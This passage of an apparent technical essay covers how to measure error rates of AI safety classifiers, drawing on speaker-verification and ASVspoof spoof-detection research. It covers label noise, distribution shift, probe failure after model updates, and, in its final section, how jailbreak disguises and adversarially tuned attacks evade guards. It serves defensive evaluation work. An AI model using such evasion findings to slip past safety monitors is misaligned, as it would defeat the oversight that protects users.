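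Khazem proposes a different method, which compares the two images in each new pair with each other and with the stored identities. It accepts the pair only if the two images' score against each other ranks high enough among all of these scores. Averaged over many runs, the false accept rate was almost exactly on target. But an operator gets only one run, and in nearly half of the individual runs the rate was above the target.

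### Many conversations from one user

Each safety classifier trial involves one user, whereas a speaker verification trial can involve two speakers, but errors can still be heavily concentrated in a few users. In a hypothetical test with 600 users and 100 harmless conversations from each, the classifier flags 30 of the 60,000 conversations, or 0.05%. All 30 come from two chemists, with 15 each.

If the tester resamples conversations, the 95% interval for the error rate is about 0.033% to 0.068%. If the tester resamples users and then conversations within each user, it is about 0% to 0.13%. The second interval is wider because in about 13% of the redraws neither chemist appears, while in others the two appear five or six times in total. It is the appropriate interval for a company about to offer the classifier to thousands of new users, because the error rate depends mostly on how many of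 them are chemists.

Resampling doesn't help when there are no false alarms, since every redraw also has none. The rule of three still works if the tester applies it to users. With 600 users and no flags, up to 3/600, or 0.5%, of users could be people whose work sets off the classifier. If the classifier flagged those users' conversations as often as it flagged the two chemists', the overall false alarm rate would be 0.075%. That is 15 times the 0.005% limit the tester would get by treating 60,000 conversations as independent.

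A large service can mostly avoid sampling the same user repeatedly. A random sample of 60,000 conversations from millions of users will contain few users more than once, and the operator can also take just one conversation from each user. Taking one per user weights all users equally, so it may underestimate the rate across all conversations if heavy users' conversations are flagged more often.

Benchmarks are more vulnerable to correlated examples, because ten specialists may have written all the harmful conversations, or a language model may have produced thousands of variations on a hundred examples. To compute a confidence interval, the tester should resample by author in the first case and by original example in the second. Red-team findings need another kind of interval, because attackers choose each attempt after seeing how the last one went.

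### Is there a "verification tax"?

Wang (2026), in *The Verification Tax*, argues that calibration error is harder to audit in better models, because overconfidence is detected through a model's errors, and fewer errors provide less evidence of it. (This is a different Wang from the one who led the ASVspoof 5 paper.)

Suppose an auditor labels m randomly chosen cases for a model with an error rate of ε. Wang proves that, apart from constants and a logarithmic factor, no method can be sure of estimating the expected calibration error more accurately than:

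(L × ε / m)^(1/3)

L limits how sharply the calibration gap can change as the model's confidence changes. Because of the cube root, halving the uncertainty takes eight times as many labels, compared with four times as many for an ordinary error rate. Wang also shows that if the calibration error is about as large as the error rate, an auditor can't detect it until m × ε is around 1, when the sample should contain about one error.

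For an error rate of 0.05%, detection becomes possible at around 2,000 labelled cases. Estimating the calibration error to within 0.05 percentage points would take about 1/ε², or 4 million cases, if L is 1 and the constants are ignored. The rule of thirty requires only 60,000.

Most of this gap comes from the choice of what to measure. A false alarm rate at a fixed threshold is a single proportion, so the cube root doesn't apply to it. A better classifier is also easier to check against a fixed limit. Suppose a regulator sets a limit of 0.1% and passes any classifier that raises no false alarms on 3,000 harmless conversations. A classifier with a true rate of 0.01% passes 74% of the time, and one with a rate of 0.08% passes 9% of the time. Checking gets harder only if the limit falls as classifiers improve, which happens when companies advertise ever lower rates.

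The proof also allows the calibration gap to take almost any shape. Wang acknowledges that if logistic regression calibration is good enough, the uncertainty shrinks with the square root of the sample size as usual. The experiments don't show whether the stricter result matters at very low error rates, because they used question-answering benchmarks on which the models' error rates were about 4% or higher.

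The assumption that the auditor labels cases at random matters most for a safety classifier. Wang shows that the cube root no longer applies when the auditor can choose which cases to label. Counting false alarms is even simpler. If a classifier flags 90 of 60,000 ordinary conversations, people need to label only those 90. Nearly all the others are harmless, and a few harmful ones among them would barely change the total number of harmless conversations. Counting misses takes much more labeling, because they are among the 59,910 conversations that the classifier didn't flag.

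Wang's result on self-evaluation is more worrying for safety classifiers. Without true labels, a model's outputs look the same whether or not its confidence is justified, and asking a second model to judge doesn't solve this in the worst case. In practice, a judge can be useful if people have measured its error rates, but those rates would have to be very low. The judge that labelled ProbGuard's data wrongly flagged 5.8% of safe answers, more than 100 times the 0.05% rate at issue here.

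### When "harmless" conversations are harmful

Suppose a tester takes 60,000 ordinary conversations and assumes that all are harmless, but 0.1% of them, or 60, are harmful. The classifier has an actual false alarm rate of 0.05% and catches 95% of harmful conversations. It will flag 30 of the 59,940 harmless conversations and 57 of the 60 harmful ones. The tester counts all 87 flags as false alarms, though 57 are correct detections, and reports a rate of 0.145%, almost three times the actual one.

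If h is the share of harmful conversations in the "harmless" set, the general formula is:

apparent false alarm rate = (1 − h) × true false alarm rate + h × detection rate

The better a classifier is at catching harm, the worse it looks.

| Classifier | True false alarm rate | Detection rate | Apparent false alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.05% | 95% | 0.145% |
| B | 0.08% | 40% | 0.120% |
| C | 0.05% | 0% | 0.050% |

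A is better than B in both respects, but B appears to have fewer false alarms. C never catches anything and gets the best result of the three.

A larger test set doesn't help, because it only narrows the confidence interval around the wrong number. To keep the distortion in A's measured rate below a tenth of its true rate, no more than about 3 of the 60,000 conversations could be harmful, and few people running a labelling project could guarantee that.

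Mislabeling harmless conversations as harmful raises the apparent miss rate. If 5% of the conversations labeled harmful are harmless, a classifier that misses 5% of real harm will appear to miss nearly 10%. A company can also make its current classifier look better by accident if it builds the harmless set from conversations that classifier let through. This removes the classifier's false alarms before the test starts, an advantage a new classifier won't have.

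### What counts as a spoof, and what counts as harm?

The organisers of ASVspoof 5 compressed some recordings with Encodec, a codec that uses a neural network to shrink audio and rebuild it. Wang and colleagues report that some participants then questioned what counts as a spoof, because a neural codec can leave traces in genuine speech that resemble those of a voice generator. Neural speech enhancement, which removes noise from a recording, might leave similar traces.

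The organisers defined a spoof by its origin, so speech from a text-to-speech or voice conversion system is a spoof, and a real person's speech remains genuine after compression. They accept that traces of machine processing may no longer be a reliable sign of a spoof, and that the definition should change over time. Compression with Encodec, a neural codec, was among the hardest conditions for the detectors. For the better half of the entries that could use outside data, the median minDCF was 0.26 with Encodec and below 0.2 in other conditions. Some of this difference may be due to detail lost in compression, and some to detectors that had learned to look for the traces of a neural network.

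Although the definition was in dispute, the organisers had records of how they had made each recording, so anyone who applied their rule to those records would assign the same labels. If the organisers adopted another rule, they could relabel the whole set without listening to it again.

Annotators of harmful content usually have no such record, so they can agree on the policy and still disagree about how to label a conversation. If the definition of harmful content changes, they have to read the conversations again.

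Agreement between annotators can also look much better than it is. If two people each mark 60 of 60,000 conversations as harmful, with no overlap, they still agree on 99.8% of the conversations. A more informative measure is how many of the conversations marked by one person were also marked by the other, which here is none.

### Repairing the labels

The easiest remedy is to have people relabel the flagged conversations. In the example above, reviewers would look at 87 conversations, find that 57 are harmful and bring the measured false alarm rate back to 0.05%. Their labels can be much less accurate than the original labels would have to be. If they get 10% of the 87 wrong in each direction, they will count about 33 false alarms instead of 30, and the measured rate will be 0.054%.

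Reviewers who know that a classifier flagged every conversation they are reviewing may be inclined to agree with it, so the tester should mix in some that it didn't flag. When comparing classifiers, the tester should relabel every conversation that any of them flagged. Otherwise only the classifier whose flags were reviewed benefits from the corrections. Relabelling flagged conversations does little to correct the measured miss rate, because the harmful conversations that every classifier missed stay in the harmless set.

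Using several annotators helps most when the tester is looking for harmful conversations in ordinary traffic. An annotator who is wrong about 1% of the time would mark about 660 of the 60,000 conversations as harmful, and about 600 of those would be harmless. With three annotators and a majority vote, only about 18 harmless conversations would be mixed in with the 60 harmful ones, as long as the annotators make their mistakes independently. They often won't, because a borderline request can confuse all three for the same reason. A clearer policy would then help more than a fourth opinion. The tester should therefore keep the individual votes, since a split vote shows where the policy is unclear.

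Graded labels avoid forcing borderline cases into one of two classes. Anthropic already sorts biology requests this way. The table below uses invented numbers to divide the same 60,000 conversations into four grades.

| Grade | Conversations | Flagged | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clearly benign | 58,000 | 6 | 0.01% |
| Very likely benign | 1,500 | 9 | 0.6% |
| Dual-use | 440 | 15 | 3.4% |
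| Clearly harmful | 60 | 57 | 95% |

Counting dual-use conversations as harmful rather than harmless lowers the classifier's false alarm rate from 0.05% to 0.025% and raises its miss rate from 5% to 86%, even though its decisions are the same. With results for the four grades side by side, readers can apply their own definition of harmful and see that the classifier rarely flags clearly benign requests.

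The grades require a larger test set, because the rule of thirty applies to each grade separately. Six flags among the clearly benign conversations are too few for a good estimate. At a rate of 0.01%, the tester would need about 300,000 such conversations to expect thirty flags.

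## What happens to error rates when real inputs differ from the test set?

The confidence intervals in the previous section describe how a result would vary on more data of the same kind. They don't account for users who write in another language, ask about new subjects or talk to a newer version of the AI model. Such changes can raise a false alarm rate from 1% to 15% while barely changing the AUC.

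### Three kinds of change

Live traffic can differ from a test set in its inputs, its share of harmful cases, or what the operator counts as harmful.

| What changes | Example | Measures that can change | Measures that stay the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| The inputs | Users start writing in a new language | All of them | None for certain |
| The share of harmful cases | The same harmful requests become ten times as common | Precision, flag rate, accuracy, F1, ECE, the best threshold | Miss rate, false alarm rate, DET curve, EER, AUC, Cllr |
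| The definition of harm | A new policy allows some dual-use biology questions | Everything that depends on labels, including both error rates | The scores and the flag rate |

For the invented classifier with two bell curves and a threshold of 3.09, if harmful conversations go from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000, precision rises from 4% to 32%, but both error rates stay the same. If a change in writing style instead raises every score by 1, the false alarm rate rises from 0.1% to 1.8% and the miss rate falls from 54% to 18%. The shift doesn't change how conversations rank by score, so a developer who tracks only the AUC or the EER would not notice it.

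Real inputs often differ from the test set in several ways at once. *BabelSafe* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark that covers 13 language settings, with French and Canadian French counted separately, and defines harm in each according to local regulations. A guard that does worse in one setting than in another may handle the language badly, or it may have been trained on a different definition of harm. The labels are also imperfect, since human annotators agreed with them only 81.6% of the time on average.

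### Fake-speech detectors on other recordings

After ASVspoof 5, the organisers invited the five best teams in the open condition to run their detectors on older data, and four accepted. Each detector scored 3,000 genuine and 3,000 fake recordings from each of six sources. The sources included ASVspoof 5 itself and In-the-Wild, a collection of real and fake clips of 58 celebrities and politicians from social media and video sites. The table gives the equal error rates that Wang and colleagues report.

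| Test recordings | T36 | T27 | T23 | T43 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASVspoof 5 | 3.4% | 3.3% | 4.2% | 4.3% |
| ASVspoof 2015 | 10.8% | 10.4% | 12.3% | 10.6% |
| ASVspoof 2019, voice access | 16.3% | 17.3% | 16.7% | 26.6% |
| ASVspoof 2021, voice access | 15.7% | 18.7% | 13.1% | 25.6% |
| ASVspoof 2021, deepfakes | 11.6% | 10.6% | 14.9% | 14.2% |
| In-the-Wild | 14.7% | 13.4% | 10.2% | 6.9% |

On datasets other than ASVspoof 5, all but one of the error rates are above 10%. An EER of 10% means about 300 errors of each kind, too many to be due to chance. T43 has both the lowest and the highest rate on unfamiliar data, so a tester with only one outside dataset could have ranked it best or worst of the four, depending on the dataset.

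These figures are also optimistic, because a user can't find the EER threshold without the correct labels. At any threshold fixed in advance, at least one of the two error rates would have equaled or exceeded the EER.

The detectors did badly even on fakes from 2015. In the main challenge, the hardest attack for teams limited to the challenge's own training data also used old technology, a system that stitches together fragments of recorded speech. The same attack was among the easiest for teams that could use outside data.

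Compression had a similar effect. The organisers compressed recordings only in the evaluation set. Encodec was the hardest codec, followed by telephone-quality codecs and then codecs that keep a wider range of frequencies. Among teams that used no outside data, the best minDCF on Encodec recordings was 0.35 and the second best was 0.55. The top three teams that did use outside data all scored below 0.2.

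More training data doesn't always help, though. Wang and colleagues trained one detector on every combination of the 2015, 2019 and ASVspoof 5 training sets, and tested each version on 14 datasets. With ASVspoof 5 data alone, the EER over all the test recordings was 15.2%. Adding the 2015 data lowered it to 12.7%, but adding the 2019 data as well raised it to 14.1%. Adding only the 2015 data cut the EER on the Sonar dataset from 25.6% to 15.5%, but raised it on Codecfake from 21.7% to 25.9%.

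### Better separation, worse decisions

New inputs can also be easier than the test set and still lead to worse decisions. Brümmer and colleagues tested a verifier that used a standard statistical model and a straight-line calibration. On very clean speech, its equal error rate (EER) was about 0.1%, but for some priors it made far more errors than someone who ignored the recordings and always gave the likelier answer. On two other datasets, it made only somewhat more errors at the Bayes threshold than a perfectly calibrated system would.

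Suppose that on a new kind of input, the invented classifier gives harmless conversations an average score of 3 and harmful ones 8, instead of 0 and 3. The two groups are now further apart, so the EER falls from 6.7% to 0.6%. But at the old threshold of 3.09, the classifier flags 46% of harmless conversations. An operator who checked only the EER would think the classifier had improved.

Brümmer and colleagues also tested a more complex verifier trained on more varied recordings. It was much better calibrated on all three datasets. Because the two verifiers differ in both design and training data, we can't tell from this comparison how much the more varied recordings helped.

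### Unfamiliar harmless text

Safety classifiers can flag harmless text because it is unfamiliar. In *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection*, Chen, Kur and colleagues (2026) built detectors that learn only from safe text and flag whatever looks unusual. They then added harmless text from a test of everyday reasoning and a set of ordinary requests for help, neither of which was in the training data. The detectors wrongly flagged between 12% and 92% of this text, depending on the language model. For three of the six models, the AUC fell below 0.5, meaning that harmful text usually scored lower than the harmless text it was tested against.

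Chen and colleagues fixed most of this by adjusting the scores with 1% of the harmful data and 1% of the new harmless data, which cut the false alarm rate to 4.1% or less. But the adjustment used examples from the same two sources as the test, so it might not help with a third. These detectors are also an extreme case because they flag inputs for being unfamiliar, though Chen and colleagues say detectors trained on both harmful and harmless data are sensitive to changes in the inputs too.

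*The Entanglement Wall* (2026) describes five probes trained to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. Their AUCs were 0.996 to 0.999 on a broad test but fell to between 0.701 and 0.860 on closely matched pairs of harmful and harmless requests. At the original thresholds, the probes flagged 48 to 69 of the 70 harmless requests. With new thresholds chosen on matched pairs, their error rates were still 23% to 33%.

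A new threshold can correct for scores that have all moved up or down together, but it can't separate harmless and harmful requests that have similar scores. A developer can tell which problem it is from the gap between actDCF, which uses the existing threshold, and minDCF, which uses the best threshold for the new data.

### Languages and dialects

The evidence on languages is mixed. *To Lie or Not to Lie?* (2026) reports that ShieldGemma 27B marked 6% of misinformation prompts as unsafe in English, 2% in Nepali and 0% in Igbo. The guard missed nearly all the prompts even in English, probably because misinformation falls outside its narrow policy in every language, so these differences are weak evidence of a language gap.

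*CREST* (2025) reports that a small guard model generalised well to languages missing from its training data, including some with little text available. This is encouraging, but the results are F1 scores, so we can infer little from them about false alarms at a strict threshold.

English isn't always the safest language. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026) examined whether AI models refuse harmful requests without a separate classifier. Of 61 model configurations, 22 were more vulnerable in English than in languages with little training data. A developer therefore can't assume that English test results are the best case, or that one correction will work for every other language.

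A classifier's error rates can differ between dialects of the same language. *How AI Fails* (2025) found that a toxicity classifier flagged one dialect group more often than another for the same content, whatever the threshold. That classifier was trained on website comments, and *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (2024) points out that conversations with AI models differ from the human-written text that older moderation tools handled. The dialect finding is a reason to test newer guards for the same fault, but it doesn't show that they have it.

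*Policy Over Purpose* (2026) offers more direct evidence on current guards. Its audit covered slurs that the targeted communities have reclaimed, and it concludes that the guards' errors disproportionately burden Black users. Of the purpose-built guards, ShieldGemma had the highest F1 and WildGuard did worst, whereas WildGuard ranked above ShieldGemma in Hu's tests on general benchmarks. A company serving people who use reclaimed slurs could easily pick the wrong guard from a general ranking.

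### How a pooled error rate hides groups

Speaker verification researchers have more experience with differences between groups, though they have not always acted on it. In *Bias in Automated Speaker Recognition*, Hutiri and Ding (2022) describe a 2013 challenge in which all 12 systems had higher error rates for women than for men, by 49% on average. People blamed the training data, which had two men for every woman, and did not pursue it further. Reporting results by group became less common after deep neural networks arrived.

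Splitting results by gender alone may hide larger differences between subgroups. In *As Biased as You Measure*, Hutiri, Patel and colleagues tested one verifier and found an EER of 3.6% for men and 3.8% for women. When they also split the results by nationality, the EER was 2.8% for Australian women and 10.6% for German women.

The choice of error measure can change which groups seem disadvantaged. Indian men had a better EER than average, 3.2% against 3.7%. But their minDCF, which depends on a threshold with fewer false alarms, was worse than average, 0.018 against 0.012.

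It also matters whether researchers subtract the groups' error rates or divide them. Hutiri and colleagues set the verifier's average false alarm rate to 0.1% and compared two published measures of bias. The first, when it counts only false alarms, is:

1 − (highest group rate − lowest group rate)

A result of 1 means that all groups have the same rate. The verifier got about 0.99, which looks almost perfectly fair. The second measure uses ratios:

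the average over groups of |ln(group rate / average rate)|

On this measure, 0 means no difference between groups, and the verifier scored about 0.65. The false alarm rate for Indian men was 0.5%, five times the average, so an impostor would need about a fifth as many attempts to get into one of their accounts. The first measure can't show this because it subtracts one tiny rate from another, and the difference is always tiny. Even a group with ten times the average rate would lower the result only to about 0.99.

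Hutiri and colleagues recommend comparing groups by the ratio of their error rates when those rates are small, as a safety classifier's false alarm rates usually are. Suppose a classifier wrongly flags 0.05% of harmless conversations overall, but 1% of those in one language, and that language makes up 1% of harmless traffic. The rate for all other languages is then about 0.04%. The two rates differ by less than one percentage point, but harmless conversations in that language are flagged about 25 times as often and account for a fifth of all false alarms.

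Ratios are less stable in small groups, however. At a rate of 0.04%, testing 2,500 conversations from one group would produce one false alarm on average, so the measured ratio could be 0 or 3 by chance. The rule of thirty applies to each group separately. Publishing the counts and both rates for every group lets readers judge the ratios.

### When the guarded model changes

A classifier can fail on text it previously handled well when developers replace the model it guards. Probes like those in Anthropic's two-stage system take as input numbers that the guarded model computes, so the probe's inputs for the same conversation change when the model does.

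Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, measured the effect across 16 updates of publicly available models. For each update, they trained a probe on the old version, set its threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts, then switched to the new version and changed nothing else. Some updates turned a base model, which continues text, into one that follows instructions. Others replaced one instruction-following model with a newer one. The table shows four of the 16 updates.

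| Update | False alarm rate, relative to before | Detection rate | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B v0.1, base to instruct | 17.4 times | 40% to 79% | 0.917 to 0.911 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct to Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 2.3 times | 77% to 84% | 0.981 to 0.981 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct v0.1 to v0.2 | 0.055 times | 74% to 37% | 0.978 to 0.973 |
| OLMo 2 7B, last training step | 1.06 times | 83% to 84% | 0.986 to 0.986 |

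In the first row, the false alarm rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%, which users would soon complain about. (The 17.4 is an average of ratios over many random splits of the prompts.) The third row is more worrying because the detection rate halved while the false alarm rate fell to about a twentieth of its earlier level. A company that watched only complaints might mistake this for an improvement.

The false alarm rate changed by at least a factor of two in 8 of the first 9 comparisons, most of which compared a base model with its instruct version. It changed that much in 3 of the other 9, most of which compared successive instruct models or training steps. A company replacing one finished chat model with another should probably expect results closer to those of the second group, although the two groups also differed in their data and in how the model received the prompts.

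The company can fix this without labeling new data by keeping a set of harmless prompts, scoring them with the new model and resetting the threshold so that the probe again flags 1% of them. Shire and Kim did this with 1,000 prompts in the first nine comparisons, and the average false alarm rate was between 0.96 and 1.02 times the target. This works because the updates moved the scores but left the ranking almost intact, with the AUC never changing by more than 0.0058.

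For the same reason, checking the AUC after an update gives almost no warning that the false alarm rate has changed. Shire and Kim tried an AUC rule on the first group of updates, testing probes at many layers of each model. The rule flagged only 1.9% of the cases in which the false alarm rate had doubled or halved. A check based on the average and spread of the stored prompts' scores flagged 92% of them.

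Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) reached a much bleaker conclusion in *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*. A small disturbance to a toxicity classifier's numerical inputs cut its AUC from 0.85 to 0.50, no better than chance. Its average confidence fell only from 0.85 to 0.73, so an operator watching confidence might have missed the failure. Sahoo and colleagues recommend retraining classifiers after every model update.

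But they simulated the disturbance rather than using a real update, and they acknowledge that real updates may behave differently. One of their simulations added the same small vector to every input. That should move all of a linear classifier's scores by nearly the same amount and preserve the ranking, so the collapse is hard to explain. Shire and Kim's results are better evidence about real updates, and they suggest resetting the threshold first and retraining only if the ranking has also got worse.

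A classifier that reads only text avoids this problem, since the same text gets the same score. But a new model writes different answers, perhaps longer or in another style, so the operator should still check the flag rate after an update.

### When the definition of harm changes

A company may also change its rules, or use one classifier in products with different rules. In *FlexGuard*, Ding, Li and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of different rules by sorting prompts and responses into five grades of severity. Only the benign grade counted as safe under strict rules, while the next two grades also counted as safe under loose rules. Qwen3Guard's F1 on prompts was 19.2% lower under the loose rules than under the strict ones, even though Ding and colleagues chose a new threshold for each.

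Part of that drop occurs because F1 depends on the share of harmful items. Half of the items were benign and the other half was split equally among four grades, so 50% of items were harmful under the strict rules and 25% under the loose ones. If a guard's false positive and false negative rates were both 15% under each set of rules, its F1 would still fall from 0.85 to 0.74. The rest of the drop may reflect a harder task, because a guard under loose rules has to distinguish moderate harm from serious harm. Reporting both error rates for each set of rules would have separated the two effects.

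Ding and colleagues propose a guard that scores severity from 0 to 100, so an operator can set the threshold at 20 for strict rules or 60 for loose ones. Moving the threshold makes the guard stricter or looser about everything, so it doesn't help an operator that decides to allow medical questions about poisons but ban something it used to permit. A guard that reads the policy along with the content could in principle adapt, but *PolicyShiftGuard* (2026) found that existing image guards often recognised risky content without reliably following changed rules.

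Disagreements about what counts as harmful can also look like labelling errors. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) argues that an English benchmark labels many harmless prompts as harmful, which inflates the guard's miss rate. The developers may be right, but they corrected the labels using the guard's own policy, so some of the supposed errors may just reflect the benchmark's stricter definition of harm.

### What an operator can do about changed inputs

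The simplest remedy is to test each condition separately. Testers of a safety classifier can report error rates by language, subject and type of user. They can also rerun the same conversations after machine translation or speech transcription, much as ASVspoof tests speech passed through codecs. Each condition needs its own large test set, though in live traffic reviewers need to read only the flagged conversations.

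An operator can also calibrate separately for each condition, for instance by setting each language's threshold so that the flag rate stays within a false alarm budget. But if the classifier separates harmful from harmless text poorly in a language, the flag rate will be on target while the miss rate is very high. Measuring the miss rate requires some harmful examples in that language.

Labels are often unavailable when the inputs first change. In *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, Leong (2026) tested a monitor that doesn't need them. It compares the distribution of the latest 100 or 200 scores with a reference sample and raises an alarm when the two differ too much. It correctly detected 87% of the changes, and with the 100-score window it took about 40 prompts on average. However, the changed traffic consisted mostly of harmful prompts and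 the reference was harmless, so the monitor mainly detected a very large rise in the share of harmful prompts. A rise from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 could not be detected from 100 scores. The monitor's false alarms also became 5.4 times as frequent on mixed traffic, unless Leong recalibrated it on similar traffic.

Monitoring live scores doesn't show whether a shift came from the users or the model. Rescoring a fixed set of stored prompts helps separate the two. If the scores on those prompts have also moved, the model or the classifier has changed; otherwise, the shift probably came from the traffic.

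The most cautious remedy from speaker recognition is to decline to decide. Ordinary calibration uses one formula for every trial, which works only if the calibration data resemble the trial. Ferrer, Nandwana and colleagues, in *Toward Fail-Safe Speaker Recognition*, describe trial-based calibration, which works as follows:

1. Compare the conditions of the new trial with those of a large stock of labelled recordings.
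2. Select the recordings that match it best.
3. Fit a calibration formula to those recordings and apply it to this trial only.
4. If there aren't enough matching recordings, reject the trial without giving a likelihood ratio.

When matching data were available, the loss from poor calibration fell almost to zero in most conditions. Without matching data, the system rejected most of the trials.

Leong's experiments show why the fourth step matters. To adapt after an alarm, Leong's system gave more weight to old examples that resembled the new traffic. For three of the four classifiers, old and new traffic looked so different that every old example got the minimum weight. The system still produced results, with no warning that it lacked suitable examples to learn from. Compressing the data before the comparison helped, but Leong measured this on only one type of change.

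A forensic examiner can report that a recording is unsuitable for comparison, but a company still has to decide how to handle a live conversation. It can send the conversation to a slower classifier or a human reviewer, or let it continue and check it later. If most of the rejected conversations are in a few languages, those users will face delays or reviews that others don't, so a tester should report both the rejection rate and the error rates for each group.

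## How should a classifier be tested against people who try to evade it?

Speech researchers call the speaker in a standard impostor trial a zero-effort impostor, because that person isn't trying to sound like the customer. The error rate on these trials is useful for an archive search, but a bank also has to worry about callers with cloned voices.

Wang and colleagues found that the ASVspoof 5 organisers' speaker verifier had an equal error rate of about 5% with zero-effort impostors and a much higher rate with spoofed speech.

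A plainly worded harmful request is like a zero-effort impostor in speaker verification, because its writer has not tried to disguise it. A classifier can catch nearly all such requests and still miss the same ones when someone disguises them.

### How ASVspoof builds its attacks

ASVspoof treats spoofs as a separate class of trial, so a complete system gets one false acceptance rate for ordinary impostors and another for spoofs. For the fifth edition, the organisers produced the spoofs in stages:

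1. They split a large collection of audiobook recordings into three parts.
2. One group of volunteers built speech synthesisers from the first part. The organisers used the resulting fakes to train stand-in spoof detectors and a stand-in speaker verifier.
3. A second group built other synthesisers from the second part, tested their fakes against the stand-ins and tuned the synthesisers to do better.
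4. The second group's tuned systems then cloned the voices in the third part.
5. For seven of the attacks in the final test, a filter then altered the fakes further.

The training data contained eight attacks, the development data eight others and the final test 16 more. A team therefore couldn't do well just by learning to recognise the attacks it had been given.

About half of the 16 new attacks, though, reuse or modify a synthesiser from the development set. Of the seven that use filters, three target only the speaker verifier, and the other four are designed to defeat the spoof detectors that most teams entered.

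The attackers also never had access to the competing systems. They tuned their fakes against the stand-ins, and the recordings were fixed before any team submitted scores. ASVspoof 5 therefore measures whether an attack developed on one detector also works on others. It can't measure how long a detector would keep working against an attacker who can test it repeatedly.

### Results by attack

MaryTTS, an old synthesiser that stitches together fragments of speech, was the hardest attack for teams without outside data, and two modern voice-cloning systems were the easiest. Teams with outside data found MaryTTS easy. Their hardest attack was a ready-made version of YourTTS, a public voice-cloning system, even though the development data included another version of it. Having an example of a technique therefore doesn't guarantee that a detector will handle other versions of that technique.

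The better half of the entries that used outside data had minDCFs between 0.075 and 0.193 across all attacks together. Wang and colleagues report a minDCF of 0.33 on the YourTTS attack alone. Even that figure is optimistic, because a minDCF calculated for one attack uses the best threshold for that attack, but an operator has to use the same threshold for all attacks.

When a filter designed to fool spoof detectors was added to a modern synthesiser, the typical minDCF rose substantially for teams without outside data. As expected, filters aimed at speaker verifiers harmed the detectors less, and the top-ranked entry did better on two of the attacks that used them.

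The best systems also ranked differently from one attack to another. Wang and colleagues conclude that the detectors had partly learned the traits of particular synthesisers. If so, the overall winner is a safe choice only for an operator who expects roughly the same mix of attacks as in the benchmark.

### Average or worst case?

A pooled miss rate is a weighted average over attacks:

pooled miss rate = the sum over attacks of (share of test cases × miss rate for that attack)

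The tester decides how many examples of each attack to include in a test, and might choose equal numbers from ten families of attack. In actual use, the attackers determine how common each attack is.

| Classifier | Miss rate, nine families | Miss rate, tenth family | Pooled miss rate | Highest miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2% | 60% | 7.8% | 60% |
| B | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |

Classifier A has the better pooled rate. But an attacker who knows about the tenth family will get past A 60% of the time and can share the method with others.

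The average miss rate across attack families is still useful. Many attackers copy methods they find online, and an operator who knows which methods are common in live traffic can weight the families accordingly. But these weights can become outdated within days as people switch to the methods that work. The highest miss rate matters more for a severe harm, where a single success could be enough to cause it.

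The highest measured miss rate tends to overstate the true rate for that attack family, because it is partly the result of chance. If a classifier's true miss rate is 5% for each of 20 families, and the tester uses 100 prompts per family, the highest of the 20 measured rates will be about 9% on average. The tester should therefore retest the worst families on fresh prompts. Even then, the result is the worst case only among the attacks somebody thought to include.

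A disguise that gets past the classifier can also make the model's answers worse, so the most successful disguise is not always the most dangerous. When Cunningham and colleagues tried two disguises on Claude Opus 4, its accuracy on a test of difficult science questions fell from 74% to 49% with one and to 32% with the other. Testers should therefore record how useful the answers are, as well as whether the classifier missed them.

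For agents that act in a physical environment, *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (2026) similarly separates the share of harmful instructions that pass the guard from the share that end in the harmful outcome. The second share is typically lower.

### Does the classifier detect harm or disguise?

Disguised requests are often harmful, so a classifier can learn to flag the disguise instead of the harm. To check for this, a tester has to vary disguise and harm separately. Mariaccia, Segerie and Dorn (2025) did this in *The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection* with a benchmark called BELLS. They collected 990 benign, borderline and harmful prompts, then used three families of jailbreak to turn them into more than 5,000 disguised versions.

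| System | Plain harmful prompts detected | Jailbreaks detected | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, asked whether a prompt is harmful | 86.6% | 86.8% | 1.5% |
| NeMo | 86.2% | 79.5% | 18.9% |
| Lakera Guard | 66.5% | 77.8% | 10.1% |
| Prompt Guard | 4.9% | 54.5% | 0.6% |
| LLM Guard | 0.2% | 79.9% | 0.0% |

(The original table appears to have the headings of the two detection columns swapped, since its figures match the paper's separate breakdown of plain prompts only the other way round. They are corrected here.)

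LLM Guard detected four-fifths of the jailbreaks but almost no plain harmful requests. A test containing only jailbreaks would have made it look nearly as good as GPT-4. Its false alarm rate of zero is also misleading, because Mariaccia and colleagues found that LLM Guard and Prompt Guard raised many false alarms on disguised harmless prompts.

A company could still use such a detector alongside a classifier that recognises harmful content. But it would have to accept false alarms for people who write in unusual ways, and it could not rely on the detector alone.

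Harmless inputs with features typical of attacks are therefore an important part of any test. *SelfGuard* (2026), which presents a guard for prompts with text and images, used 218 harmless examples of each of three such features. Of the examples with dangerous-sounding wording, SelfGuard flagged 18%, while the guards it was compared with flagged 45% to 82%. The examples were chosen to be difficult, so these percentages aren't estimates of the false alarm rate in ordinary traffic.

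BELLS is now dated. It tested models such as GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Mariaccia and colleagues concluded that general-purpose models beat specialised guards. Its 2026 successor, *BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia), tested 28 systems from 17 providers on 11 categories of harm and 13 attack techniques. The best specialised guards now detect about 95% of ordinary harmful content, compared with 94% for the leading general-purpose models. The guards have false alarm rates of 2% or less and cost about a tenth as much.

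General-purpose models remain better than specialised guards at detecting jailbreaks and have fewer false alarms on them, but they cost 10 to 50 times as much. The guards have caught up on plain requests but not on disguised ones, a difference that a single combined score would not have shown. The French AI safety centre CeSIA develops the benchmark and publishes results on a live leaderboard, according to its *BELLS-O (BELLS Operational)* page.

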